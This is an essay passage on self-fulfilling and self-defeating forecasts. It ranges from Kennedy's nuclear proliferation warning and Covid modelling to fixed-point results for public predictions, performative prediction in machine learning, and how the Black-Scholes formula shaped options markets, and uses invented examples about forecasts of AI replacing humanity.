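He also made conditional forecasts for nearer dates. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes his fear that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful" in negotiating a nuclear test ban. Realtime1960s, a chronicle of the decade's news, also gives his figure for 1975.

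| Year | Kennedy's fear without a test ban | Countries that had exploded a nuclear device | With Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6 | 7 |

The condition makes the forecast hard to score. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not sign, and the treaty allowed underground tests, such as India's first nuclear explosion in 1974. Kennedy got only part of what he wanted, and he had not said how many nuclear powers to expect in that case.

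The usual argument that the world heeded the warning rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers, and the other members promised not to acquire the weapons. Today nine countries have them. Sokolski (2021) counts four outside the treaty: Israel, Pakistan, India and North Korea. (North Korea joined in 1985 and later announced its withdrawal.)

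So the weapons spread mainly to countries that the treaty did not bind. This would happen if the treaty worked, but also if countries that wanted a bomb refused to join. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* stresses how weak the treaty was at first, with no effective verification. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes.

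There is a good case that the forecast was simply too high. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) surveyed predictions by intelligence agencies and independent experts from the beginning of the Cold War, and found that they were persistently inaccurate and mostly too pessimistic. The independent experts were less accurate than the agencies. If governments' responses had been the only reason for the early errors, later forecasters could have learned to allow for them. Later forecasts were still too high, which suggests a mistake in how forecasters thought about the subject. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) identifies a likely one, the assumption that a law of history keeps the number of nuclear powers rising.

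Some countries also tried to build the bomb and failed. Hymans compared dedicated weapons projects since the start of the nuclear age and found that recent ones had fared much worse than earlier ones, although many of the technical secrets had long been public. A forecaster who counted every country with the money and the scientists would therefore have overestimated how many would get the bomb.

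Other causes also contributed. O'Neil attributes restraint to the norms that the treaty and its institutions promoted, to leaders' moral aversion to nuclear weapons, and to extended deterrence, in which a nuclear power promises to defend its allies. The United States had made such promises to West Germany and Japan before Kennedy's forecast. In a 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, does give policy some of the credit, judging that the United States and other countries have been relatively successful at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

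Kennedy's announcement itself probably changed little. Ireland had been pressing for a treaty at the United Nations since 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961, more than a year before he spoke. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, then gave Washington a new reason to hurry. More plausibly, many forecasts of this kind, including secret ones that only officials read, kept governments working on the problem. If so, the forecasts were partly self-defeating as a group, though they were also partly wrong.

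### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, which used a computer simulation to compare policies against Covid-19. They estimated that if nobody did anything, 81% of people in Great Britain and the United States would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

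They called that scenario unlikely. It assumed that governments would take no measures and that people would not change their behaviour voluntarily. Isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping older people away from others might halve the deaths, but patients would still overwhelm hospitals. The report therefore recommended suppression, with the whole population distancing until a vaccine arrived, possibly 18 months later.

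Britain went into lockdown a week after publication. Over the next two years, doctors in the United Kingdom recorded Covid-19 on about 190,000 death certificates. The report's figure of 510,000 deaths assumed that neither the government nor the public would respond to the epidemic. That condition never held, so the lower toll doesn't show that the report was alarmist. Vaccines, which Britain began giving in December 2020, also saved many lives. They count only partly as an outside cause, because suppression was meant to keep people alive until vaccines arrived.

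This defence doesn't show that 510,000 was right. Sweden, which had no general lockdown that spring, allows a partial check on models of this type. Gardner and colleagues (2020), who built on the Imperial team's work, forecast a median of 96,000 deaths under Sweden's strategy at the time, with demand for intensive care peaking in May. Sweden kept broadly to that strategy and had recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths by the start of July. The forecast failed badly even though its condition more or less held. One likely reason is that Swedes avoided one another without being ordered to.

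People used Report 9 to judge what would happen without government measures, but its figure of 510,000 deaths was for a country in which nobody reacts at all. A minister deciding on a lockdown needs to know how many people will die if the government does nothing and the public reacts as it likes. The figure could have been correct for the imaginary country and still too high for Britain without government measures.

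In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), van Basshuysen, White, Khosrowi and Frisch argued that the report may have changed the epidemic through scientific advice, through government policy, and through individuals who heard the numbers and took more care. They argued that such influence can make a model worse at predicting an epidemic, but that a model can also succeed by changing the epidemic's course.

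The timing is consistent with a strong effect on policy, since the British prime minister told people to avoid non-essential contact the day the report came out. But Italy had locked down a week earlier and Spain two days earlier. British planners already had a worst case of about half a million deaths, and government advisers had seen the Imperial team's results before the public did. Much of the report's influence on the British government may therefore have come before publication. Publication may have had more effect on foreign governments and the public, though they were also watching the news from Italian hospitals.

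A model that changes events with its warning deserves credit only if the danger was real and the response did more good than harm. An invented death toll might have emptied the streets just as quickly, but it would not have been a good forecast.

### Who gets credit when nothing happens

The economist Alex Tabarrok named the problem of the successful warning in *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025): "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but few would have praised him for steering around it. One critic of Tabarrok's work cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as exaggerated because the predicted disaster never came.

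Tabarrok argues that if voters see an avoided disaster as an overreaction, a politician does better to wait for the emergency and handle it well than to prevent it. He cites Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, which found that planners had focused on coping with a pandemic's effects rather than stopping its spread.

Evidence for this comes from American elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

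The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a later paper, published in 2022 by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found more public support for preparedness than legislators assume. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people may want flood defences and still fail to reward the politician who built them. A relief payment is easier to see than a flood that never happened, and voters may have no way of knowing whether the defences were any good. But if legislators underestimate public support, some of their neglect of preparedness comes from a mistaken belief that they could correct.

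In Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), Tabarrok proposes measures that he thinks can survive ordinary political incentives, including testing wastewater for disease, prediction markets, and libraries of vaccines developed in advance.

People whose forecasts were simply wrong can also claim to have prevented the disaster. In 1954 a small group around Dorothy Martin expected the world to end on 21 December. Unintended Consequences recounts that when it did not, they concluded that their all-night vigil had spread so much light that God had saved everyone. Nothing that happened afterwards could have proved them wrong. Their claim differs from the claim about ozone because nobody can describe, let alone measure, how sitting up all night would prevent the end of the world.

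### Jonas and Dupuy on prophecies of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that a prophet of doom could deserve credit when the prophecy failed. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology gives people the power to destroy the conditions for human life, and that they can't rely on trial and error to avoid doing so. He wanted people to give pessimistic predictions more weight than optimistic ones when the two conflict and so much is at stake. He also thought they had a duty to imagine distant harms vividly enough to fear them.

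"The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", Jonas wrote. He thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists later if things had not turned out so badly, since being wrong might be their merit. It is not always a merit, as Martin's group shows. Jonas's prophet is giving a conditional warning, even if the condition is unstated, and does not have to believe that doom is certain.

In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that people fail to prevent catastrophes mainly because they do not believe what they know. He drew on the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war with Germany had seemed both probable and impossible until it broke out in 1914. Dupuy thought that people will not find a catastrophe real enough to act on as long as it is only one possible future among many. His remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is to treat the catastrophe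 as certain to avert it.

Dupuy illustrates this with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. People ask who has died, and he answers that they have, in a catastrophe that will take place tomorrow. He is mourning them now because tomorrow nobody will be left to do it. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the prophecy may become false.

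One objection is that if a catastrophe is certain, it cannot be averted. If the carpenter can make the prophecy false, the flood was not certain, and Noah persuaded him with a falsehood. The method also seems to undermine itself, because people must go on believing in the catastrophe to keep working, but they can no longer believe it will happen if they expect their work to succeed.

Dupuy replies by distinguishing two ways of thinking about time. In the ordinary one, the past is fixed and the future branches according to what people choose. In the other, which he calls "projected time", people treat the future as fixed and react to it, and their reactions must bring about that same future. A catastrophe that people foresee and then completely prevent fails this test, as the objection shows. Dupuy's solution is to keep the catastrophe in the fixed future. People keep it at bay unless there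 is an accident, and a small possibility of an accident always remains.

Dupuy's model is nuclear deterrence. If deterrence worked perfectly, nobody would have to take nuclear war seriously, and the fear that sustains deterrence would fade. Because missiles might be launched by mistake, leaders still see nuclear war as part of the future and stay careful. Dupuy holds that the accident and its absence both belong to a single future, so he denies that the remaining risk is an ordinary probability, with chance deciding between two possible futures.

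His reply depends mostly on that denial, which is hard to accept. A catastrophe that will happen only if there is an accident is not certain in any usual sense. Once Dupuy grants this, his position looks much like a standing warning that the danger is permanent and prevention must never stop. The deterrence model also fits some dangers better than others. Leaders may have to fear nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist, but the ozone layer can recover whether or not anyone still fears its loss.

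Dupuy's psychological claim could be true even if his account of time is not. People may well work harder against a disaster they picture as settled. But they must also think, as the carpenter did, that they can still make the prediction false, because a fatalist who hears Noah's warning has no reason to help build the ark.

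## Whether a published forecast can be correct

John Venn thought that a prophet could not allow for the audience's reaction in advance and still announce the truth. In the 1920s, research institutes were using new statistical methods to predict booms and slumps. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, a young economist in Vienna, made a similar argument that such economic forecasting was impossible in principle.

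*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reason. A widely circulated forecast from an authority will cause economic activity that changes the outcome it was meant to predict. The forecaster could try to predict this reaction too and publish a corrected figure, but people would then react to that figure, and the forecaster would have to correct it again.

Morgenstern illustrated this regress with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes is fleeing by train to Dover. If he stays on to the end, Moriarty will catch him, so he should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty is just as clever and will expect that, so Holmes should go to Dover after all, which Moriarty can also work out. Whatever one of them decides, the other can defeat it by thinking one step further.

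A 1929 review in the Journal of Political Economy credited Morgenstern with "courage of high order" for challenging institutes that were spending heavily on business forecasts. Hendry and Morgan (1995) reprinted the review as *Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting*.

The comparison with Holmes is a weaker objection to forecasting than it looks, because Holmes is trying to make Moriarty's prediction wrong and most people who hear a forecast are not. A farmer who hears that wheat will be expensive plants more of it without caring whether the forecast turns out to be right. An endless series of corrections to a forecast can also converge on a definite number if each correction is smaller than the one before. Morgenstern later found a solution to Holmes's problem. In his 1944 book on game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, Holmes and Moriarty each pick a station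 at random, with odds chosen so that neither can gain by trying to outguess the other.

### The answer of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a public prediction could change events and still come true. They studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers decide how much to produce based partly on the published forecast.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of a bushel of wheat is always $9 minus half the price farmers expect, because farmers who expect a high price plant more. Farmers now expect $8, so an economist correctly calculates in private that the price will be $5. But if the economist publishes that forecast and farmers believe it, they plant less and the price is $6.50. Publishing $6.50 would lead to $5.75, and publishing $5.75 would lead to about $6.13. The error halves each time as the forecasts approach $6, and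 publishing $6 would lead to a price of exactly $6.

Herbert Simon gave the same answer for election polls in the same year. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that Simon had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A poll can have a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the candidate they expect to win, or an underdog effect, in which they move away. For example, a candidate might get 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but lose a fifth of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A published forecast of 52% would then be wrong, because the candidate would get 51.6%, but a forecast of about 51.7% would be correct.

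Both results use a response function, f(p), which gives the actual probability of an event once someone has announced the probability p for it. (In the examples above, it gives a price or a share of the vote.) A public forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of the function. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one fixed point exists if the response stays within bounds and is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps.

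Their proofs use a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which is easy to see in one dimension. Imagine a square with the announced probability running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability from 0 to 1 up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks every forecast that turns out to be correct. The response function is a curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the lowest possible point, and ends on or below it, because the diagonal ends at the highest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that you cannot draw such a curve without either touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

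The same argument in algebra uses the gap between the result and the forecast, g(p) = f(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which cannot be negative. At p = 1 it is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p.

Brouwer's full theorem covers forecasts of several things at once. A forecaster might publish the chance that AI will replace humanity by 2035, by 2050 and by 2100, and people might react to all three figures together. If their reaction is continuous, at least one set of figures would be correct once published.

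The theorem answers Morgenstern's claim that public forecasting is impossible in principle. But it does not show which number is correct, and more than one may be.

### Four ways the public might respond

Four invented response functions show what can happen when the forecast is of replacement.

In the first case, forecasts discourage people from resisting, and f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p. The chance of replacement is 10% if everyone thinks it impossible and 70% if everyone thinks it certain. The correct forecast solves p = 0.1 + 0.6p, which gives 25%. A forecaster who announces 10% makes the chance 16%, and then announcing 16% makes it 19.6%. Each revision closes 40% of the remaining gap, so the forecasts climb towards 25%.

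Now suppose that forecasts alarm people into preventing replacement, so that f(p) = 0.7 − 0.6p. Forecasts are then self-defeating, but a forecast of 0.7/1.6, or 43.75%, would still be exactly right. Starting again from 10%, the revised forecasts jump to 64%, fall to 31.6% and rise to 51%, overshooting the correct forecast by less each time.

People may also do nothing until a forecast reaches some threshold. Suppose that governments act only if the announced probability is 50% or more, and that the chance of replacement is 80% if they do not act and 20% if they do. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 50% leaves the chance at 80% and any forecast of 50% or above lowers it to 20%. The curve jumps over the diagonal, which the theorem rules out by assuming continuity. A forecaster who keeps revising will alternate between 80% and 20% forever, much as Morgenstern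 feared.

The last response function is an S-shaped curve:

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

In this case, low forecasts leave people confident enough to keep control of AI, while high ones persuade most of them to give up. Three forecasts are correct: about 5.3%, exactly 50%, and about 94.7%. A forecaster who keeps revising will end up near 5.3% after starting at 45%, and near 94.7% after starting at 55%. If a forecast is even slightly off 50%, revisions move it further away.

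| Response function | Successive forecasts (%) | Correct forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.6p | 10, 16, 19.6, 21.8, 23.1, 23.8 | 25 |
| 0.7 − 0.6p | 10, 64, 31.6, 51.0, 39.4, 46.4 | 43.75 |
| 0.8 below 50%, otherwise 0.2 | 10, 80, 20, 80, 20, 80 | none |
| S-shaped, starting at 45% | 45, 41.1, 34.5, 24.5, 13.6, 7.2 | 5.3, 50, 94.7 |
| S-shaped, starting at 55% | 55, 58.9, 65.5, 75.5, 86.4, 92.8 | 5.3, 50, 94.7 |

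In the S-shaped case, forecasts of 5.3% and 94.7% would each be true if announced and believed, so a forecaster who has to choose between them needs a reason other than accuracy. Humanity would probably keep control of the future under the first forecast and lose it under the second.

The claim that replacement is inevitable implies a flat response function close to 1, where the chance of replacement is, say, 99% whatever anyone forecasts. On the S-shaped curve, by contrast, a forecast of 94.7% is correct only because people believe it.

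### Objections to the proof

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was wrong to treat votes as a continuous quantity. Votes come in whole numbers, so the result changes in jumps as the forecast changes, and it may never equal the forecast. This is true, but it matters little when the jumps are small. If adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than ten votes, some forecast will be right to within ten votes, which is accurate enough for polling.

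Aubert's objection is more serious where a few people make the decisions. Millions of voters have different thresholds for changing their minds, so their combined response to a forecast is fairly smooth. A treaty or an emergency law either passes or does not, and the outcome may depend on whether one alarming number reaches a handful of officials. Replacement seems to fall between these cases, since public opinion matters but a few companies and governments build and regulate the most capable systems.

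A very steep response causes almost as much trouble as a jump. Suppose that the chance of replacement falls in a straight line from 80% to 20% as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%. The response is now continuous, and a forecast of 50% is correct. But announcing 50.1% will make the chance 47%. Announcing 47% will then make it 80%, and after that the forecasts alternate between 80% and 20% as before.

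Aubert also held that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about society, or even what is possible in it. Simon's proof does not need to, because it shows only that a correct forecast exists if people respond in a certain way. Whether they do has to be observed. Aubert thought the proof redundant as well, because everyone already knew from past elections that published forecasts can come true. That is a fair point about elections, though a poll can also be right because nobody paid attention to it. There is no comparable record for replacement, so anyone asking whether a correct public forecast of it is possible has to rely on reasoning like Simon's.

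### Knowing how far people will believe you

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, raises a practical problem with Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result. To find the correct forecast, the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement. A correct forecast may therefore exist that no forecaster can find.

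The correct forecast of 25% for the discouraging response, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, assumed that everyone believes the announcement. Now suppose that only half the public believes it, the other half still thinks the chance is 10%, and the outcome depends on the average belief. The correct forecast falls to about 18.6%. If the unconvinced half instead thinks the chance is 50%, the correct forecast rises to about 35.7%. A forecaster who understood AI perfectly could therefore still publish the wrong number by misjudging how many people would believe them.

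Palacio-Vera also describes an extension by the economist Kurt Rothschild, who in 1964 added public forecasts to the "cobweb" model, in which farmers plant crops such as wheat long before they know the price. If the forecasts are perfect and the market is stable, the price swings by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. If the forecasts are not perfect, the price never reaches its equilibrium, even when farmers only partly believe them.

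Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's research with a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. Jordan found that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Using more data can make a correct forecast impossible. An invented case, much simpler than Jordan's model, shows one way this can happen. A forecaster has seen the secret result of a safety test on a new AI system. The result was equally likely to be good or bad. After a good result, the chance of replacement is 20%. After a bad result, it is 60%, unless governments learn of the result and act, which would lower it to 20%.

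Suppose the forecaster publishes a higher number after a bad test result than after a good one. Governments can work out from the higher number that the test went badly. They act, the chance of replacement falls to 20%, and the higher number is wrong. Suppose instead that the forecaster publishes 20% whatever the result. Governments then learn nothing from the forecast and don't act, so after a bad result the chance is 60% and the forecast is wrong.

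A forecaster who ignored the test could publish 40% and be right on average, but the average risk would then be 40%. If the forecaster instead published the higher number after a bad result, that forecast would be wrong, but the average risk would be only 20%. The correct forecast is more dangerous in this case because it leaves out information that governments need.

### Trackers and hermits

Grunberg and Modigliani treated the public's response as a single function. Palacio-Vera builds it up from individuals who each choose between two actions, such as cooperating or not. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. Bank depositors are trackers, since each wants to withdraw money if the others are going to. Drivers choosing between two routes are hermits, since each wants the road the others avoid.

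After each round, people in the model also compare what they expected with what happened and adjust their expectations, usually by less than the full error. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster had to know how people form their expectations and how far they will believe an announcement, but actual forecasters know neither.

If the group contains a significant share of hermits, it settles into an equilibrium that depends on people's incentives and not on what anyone forecast. For example, when too many drivers choose one road, some of them switch next time. A forecaster who can work out the equilibrium can publish it and eventually be right, even if people only half believe the forecast. The exception is when everyone is a hermit and corrects the whole of the last error, in which case the group swings back and forth forever.

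In a group of only trackers, any level of cooperation can sustain itself if people expect it, so a forecaster working in private has nothing stable to predict. A public forecast, however, will be correct if everyone believes it, because it creates the expectation that makes it true. If people only partly believe it, the public forecast can be wrong, but a forecaster who knows how much they discount it can still predict the outcome privately. In Palacio-Vera's example, the forecaster announces that seven-eighths of the group will cooperate, knows that the real share will be half of that, and privately records the correct figure of seven-sixteenths.

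People who could affect whether AI replaces humanity might plausibly be trackers, who do what they expect others to do, or hermits, who do what they expect others not to do. A company that builds more powerful systems because it expects its rivals to do so and a government that will sign a treaty only if others sign are both trackers. A donor who pays for research on controlling AI because hardly anyone else does is a hermit. If the people who matter are mostly trackers, a widely believed forecast of replacement could help bring it about, even if the forecaster had no good evidence for it.

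Palacio-Vera's more comforting result for groups with hermits is harder to apply because it depends on people finding out that they were wrong and trying again. Palacio-Vera also acknowledges that the model leaves out thresholds, points beyond which an event happens all at once. Losing control of the future to AI could be such a threshold. Unlike drivers who choose the crowded road and can choose again the next morning, people who put too little effort into controlling AI might not get another chance.

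### Models that change their own data

Computer scientists encountered Morgenstern's problem again when companies began using machine learning to make decisions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a borrower may default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative, a word that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and others had used for economic models that shape markets.

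The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, use it again, and repeat. The forecaster above did this by announcing 10%, then 16%, then 19.6%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining would leave it unchanged because it is already the best model for the data it helps produce. For a single probability, a stable prediction is a fixed point.

They proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak enough, compared with how sharply the measure of error penalises departures from the best model. For a single probability and squared errors, the response function must always be less steep than the diagonal. The two straight-line examples meet this condition, since the result changes by only 0.6 points for each point of the forecast. If the influence is stronger, retraining may never settle. In one of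 their examples, the event happens if the prediction is below one half and does not happen otherwise, so the retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A stable prediction need not be the one with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error after taking its own influence into account. Here, a forecast's error is the square of its distance from the result, which is 1 if replacement happens and 0 if it does not. With the discouraging response, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, the stable forecast of 25% has an expected error of 0.1875. Announcing 0% would be false, because the chance of replacement would then be 10%, but its expected error would be only 0.10. The error is smaller because the announcement makes replacement less likely, and an event with a 10% chance is easier to predict than one with a 25% chance.

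Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning and steering. A forecaster can reduce error by understanding the world better or by pushing it towards an outcome that is easier to predict. Steering made humanity safer in the last example, but nothing ensures that it will. On the S-shaped curve, forecasts of 5.3% and 94.7% have the same expected error, about 0.05, although replacement is nearly eighteen times as likely under the second.

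Perdomo proved that a prediction can pass every test of agreement with the results and still have the largest error of any available prediction. For example, the 50% forecast on the S-shaped curve is correct, since replacement then has a 50% chance. But its expected error is 0.25, and every other forecast from 0% to 100%, including all the false ones, would have a lower expected error. Morgenstern's critics set out to show that a published forecast could agree with the results, but such agreement is a weak standard for a good forecast.

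It is also easier to check whether a prediction is stable than whether it is optimal. To check stability, a company can collect data while its model is in use and see whether another model would fit them better. The data show much less about what would have happened if the company had used a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because nothing the forecaster observes challenges the prediction. If everyone put the probability of replacement at 94.7%, the evidence would support that forecast, and nobody would see that a forecast of 5.3% would have been just as accurate if everyone had believed it instead.

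Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies responses that have a constant part and a part proportional to the forecast, like the two straight-line examples. Two rounds of retraining are enough to determine such a response fully. For example, the forecasts 10%, 16% and 19.6% rise by 6 points and then by 3.6, and the second change divided by the first gives the strength of the feedback, 0.6. A forecaster can then calculate the correct figure of 25% without further retraining.

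Hardt also shows that retraining can settle even when the feedback is very strong, if the forecaster shrinks each new prediction by a suitable amount. The resulting numbers are too low, but they still rank the cases correctly as long as the feedback is equally strong for all of them. That may be enough to identify a website's best videos, but it is less useful for forecasts of replacement, where people want to know how large the risk is.

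Perdomo shows that even when the response to a forecast jumps at a threshold, a forecaster can do well by choosing predictions partly at random, as Holmes and Moriarty do in game theory. If governments act once the forecast reaches 50%, the forecaster could toss a coin in each case and announce either 49.9% or 50%. Governments would act in about half of the cases, so over a long series the event would happen about half the time, in line with the forecasts. A critic who separated the two figures would find that the event followed 80% of the forecasts of 49.9% and only 20% of the forecasts of 50%. Perdomo's specific guarantees apply to tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, which give nearly the same result for 49.9% as for 50%.

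### When the event can happen only once

A bank makes thousands of loans, so it can observe how often borrowers default under one model and then under another. Nobody can observe whether a forecast of 10% made the chance of replacement 16%, because replacement will either happen or not, and both results are compatible with 10%, 16% and 25%. Hardt's method of recovering the response from two rounds of retraining needs measurements like the bank's, which are not available for replacement.

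A forecaster can still work through the revisions mentally, asking how people would react to 10%, then to 16%, and so on. The final number is correct only if the forecaster is right about how people would react. Two forecasters who agree on every technical question could publish 25% and 43.75% because one thinks people will lose heart and the other thinks they will take precautions.

People's response to a forecast may also change while the forecaster is trying to estimate it. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model has the same effect whenever someone uses it. But people who have heard forecasts of replacement for decades may react differently from people hearing one for the first time, and a public that has just seen a figure of 64% may not believe the same forecaster's 31.6% a month later. Hardt finds that the strength of the feedback can no longer be estimated from two rounds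 if the response is changing for other reasons.

Choosing between forecasts of 49.9% and 50% by tossing a coin also loses most of its value. It makes the forecasts match the results over a long series, but the world would get only one toss. If the toss selected 49.9%, governments would do nothing and the chance of replacement would be 80%.

Even the meaning of "correct" is less clear for a single event. Suppose that governments will act if the forecast reaches some threshold, but the forecaster knows only that the threshold lies between 40% and 60%, with every value equally likely. If the forecaster announces 50%, there is an even chance that governments will act. The forecaster's own probability of replacement is then the average of 20% (if they act) and 80% (if they don't), which is 50%, so the announcement is honest. An official who knew the threshold would put the chance at either 20%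 or 80% and would call the announcement badly wrong.

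## Performativity: how models and roadmaps shape what they describe

Computer scientists took the word "performative" from sociologists, who had taken it from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. In a BBC radio talk in 1956, Austin pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one. A groom who says "I do" is getting married, not making a claim that might be true or false. As Austin put it, "I am not reporting on a marriage, I am indulging in it". The words work only if both partners are free to marry and the person conducting the ceremony has the authority to do so.

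In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics. He thought that economics helps create the economy that economists claim to observe. One of his examples was a strawberry auction in the Sologne region of France. An adviser trained in economics helped growers set it up, with standard batches of fruit, an electronic price display, and separate rooms for buyers and sellers. The auction resembled the perfect market in economics textbooks because the adviser had designed it that way.

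Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy starts with a false belief, but nobody at the strawberry auction had to believe anything false. A model can change behaviour through a building, a contract, a price list or a plan. Biggs describes how contracts made a theory about companies come true. Economists assumed that firms maximise profits, but half a century ago the evidence contradicted them. Some economists argued that managers needed better incentives, and companies began to pay them partly in stock options, which become more valuable when the share price rises. Firms now probably pursue short-term profit more than they did, and the options affect even managers who have never heard of the theory.

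Biggs nevertheless counts theories of this kind as self-fulfilling prophecies. He concedes that his second condition, that someone mistakes cause and effect, is harder to apply to them, because people who act on a theory may partly know they are making it true.

### Four grades of performativity

In *Is Economics Performative?*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) distinguished several versions of the idea that economics does things as well as describing them. Performativity is "generic" when people outside universities use a piece of economics, and "effective" when their use of it makes a difference. In the strong version, called "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a model makes the world more like the model. In counterperformativity, using a model makes the world less like it.

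| Grade | What using the model does | Example from options trading |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Nothing more than being of use to someone | Traders consult sheets of theoretical prices |
| Effective | Changes what people do | Traders compare options by a number that only the model supplies |
| Barnesian | Makes the world more like the model | Traders remove price differences that the model rules out |
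| Counterperformative | Makes the world less like the model | Investors following the model worsen a crash that it treats as impossible |

The weakest claim, that some theory has helped shape a market, is easy to show and almost trivial. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, observes that an options exchange, unlike Halley's comet, cannot continue without the people who run it. Their ideas are bound to shape it somehow.

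### How option prices came to fit a formula

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed "strike price" on or before a certain date. Around 1970 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes worked out what such an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, whose father coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", gave their derivation its modern form.

It relies on copying the option. An investor can borrow money, buy some of the shares, and keep adjusting the number so that the holding pays exactly what the option would pay. Two things that always pay the same should cost the same, because otherwise traders could buy the cheaper one, sell the dearer one and pocket the difference without risk. The price of a call option is then

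C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate on a safe loan. N(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. The share's volatility, σ, measures how much its price fluctuates. A trader can look up S, K, T and r but has to estimate σ.

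The derivation assumes that trading costs nothing and that share prices follow a random walk in which enormous jumps almost never happen. Both assumptions were false in 1973 and still are.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first exchange devoted to options, opened on 26 April 1973. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that a trader, Mathew Gladstein, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices for the opening. Actual prices that day were 30 to 40% higher. Gladstein called Scholes in a panic and told him the model was a joke. Scholes checked the figures and persuaded him that the market was wrong, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell overpriced options.

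Prices soon fell towards the levels that the formula implied. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argued that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to look for bargains, not because it described a pattern that already existed.

Traders did this by running the formula backwards. For an option to buy a $100 share for $100 in three months, with interest at 5% and the share's volatility at 20%, the formula gives a price of about $4.60. If the option sells for $6.20, the formula matches that price only when the volatility is about 28%, which traders call the option's implied volatility. They could compare dozens of options on the same share using one number for each, and they began to talk about buying and selling volatility.

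In the model, volatility is a property of the share, so every option on that share should have the same implied volatility. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding pairs of options that broke this rule. Suppose one option has an implied volatility of 25% and another on the same share has 30%. A trader buys the first, which raises its price, and sells the second, which lowers its price, so the gap narrows. The financial economist Mark Rubinstein later tested the model mainly by looking for such gaps, and it broadly passed. MacKenzie and Bamford suggest that it passed partly because traders using the model had been closing the gaps.

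The model also made options respectable. One regulator had compared them to marijuana and thalidomide, and many people thought of options trading as gambling. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, said that Black and Scholes's work made the gambling objection go away, because traders could now present their trading as efficient pricing.

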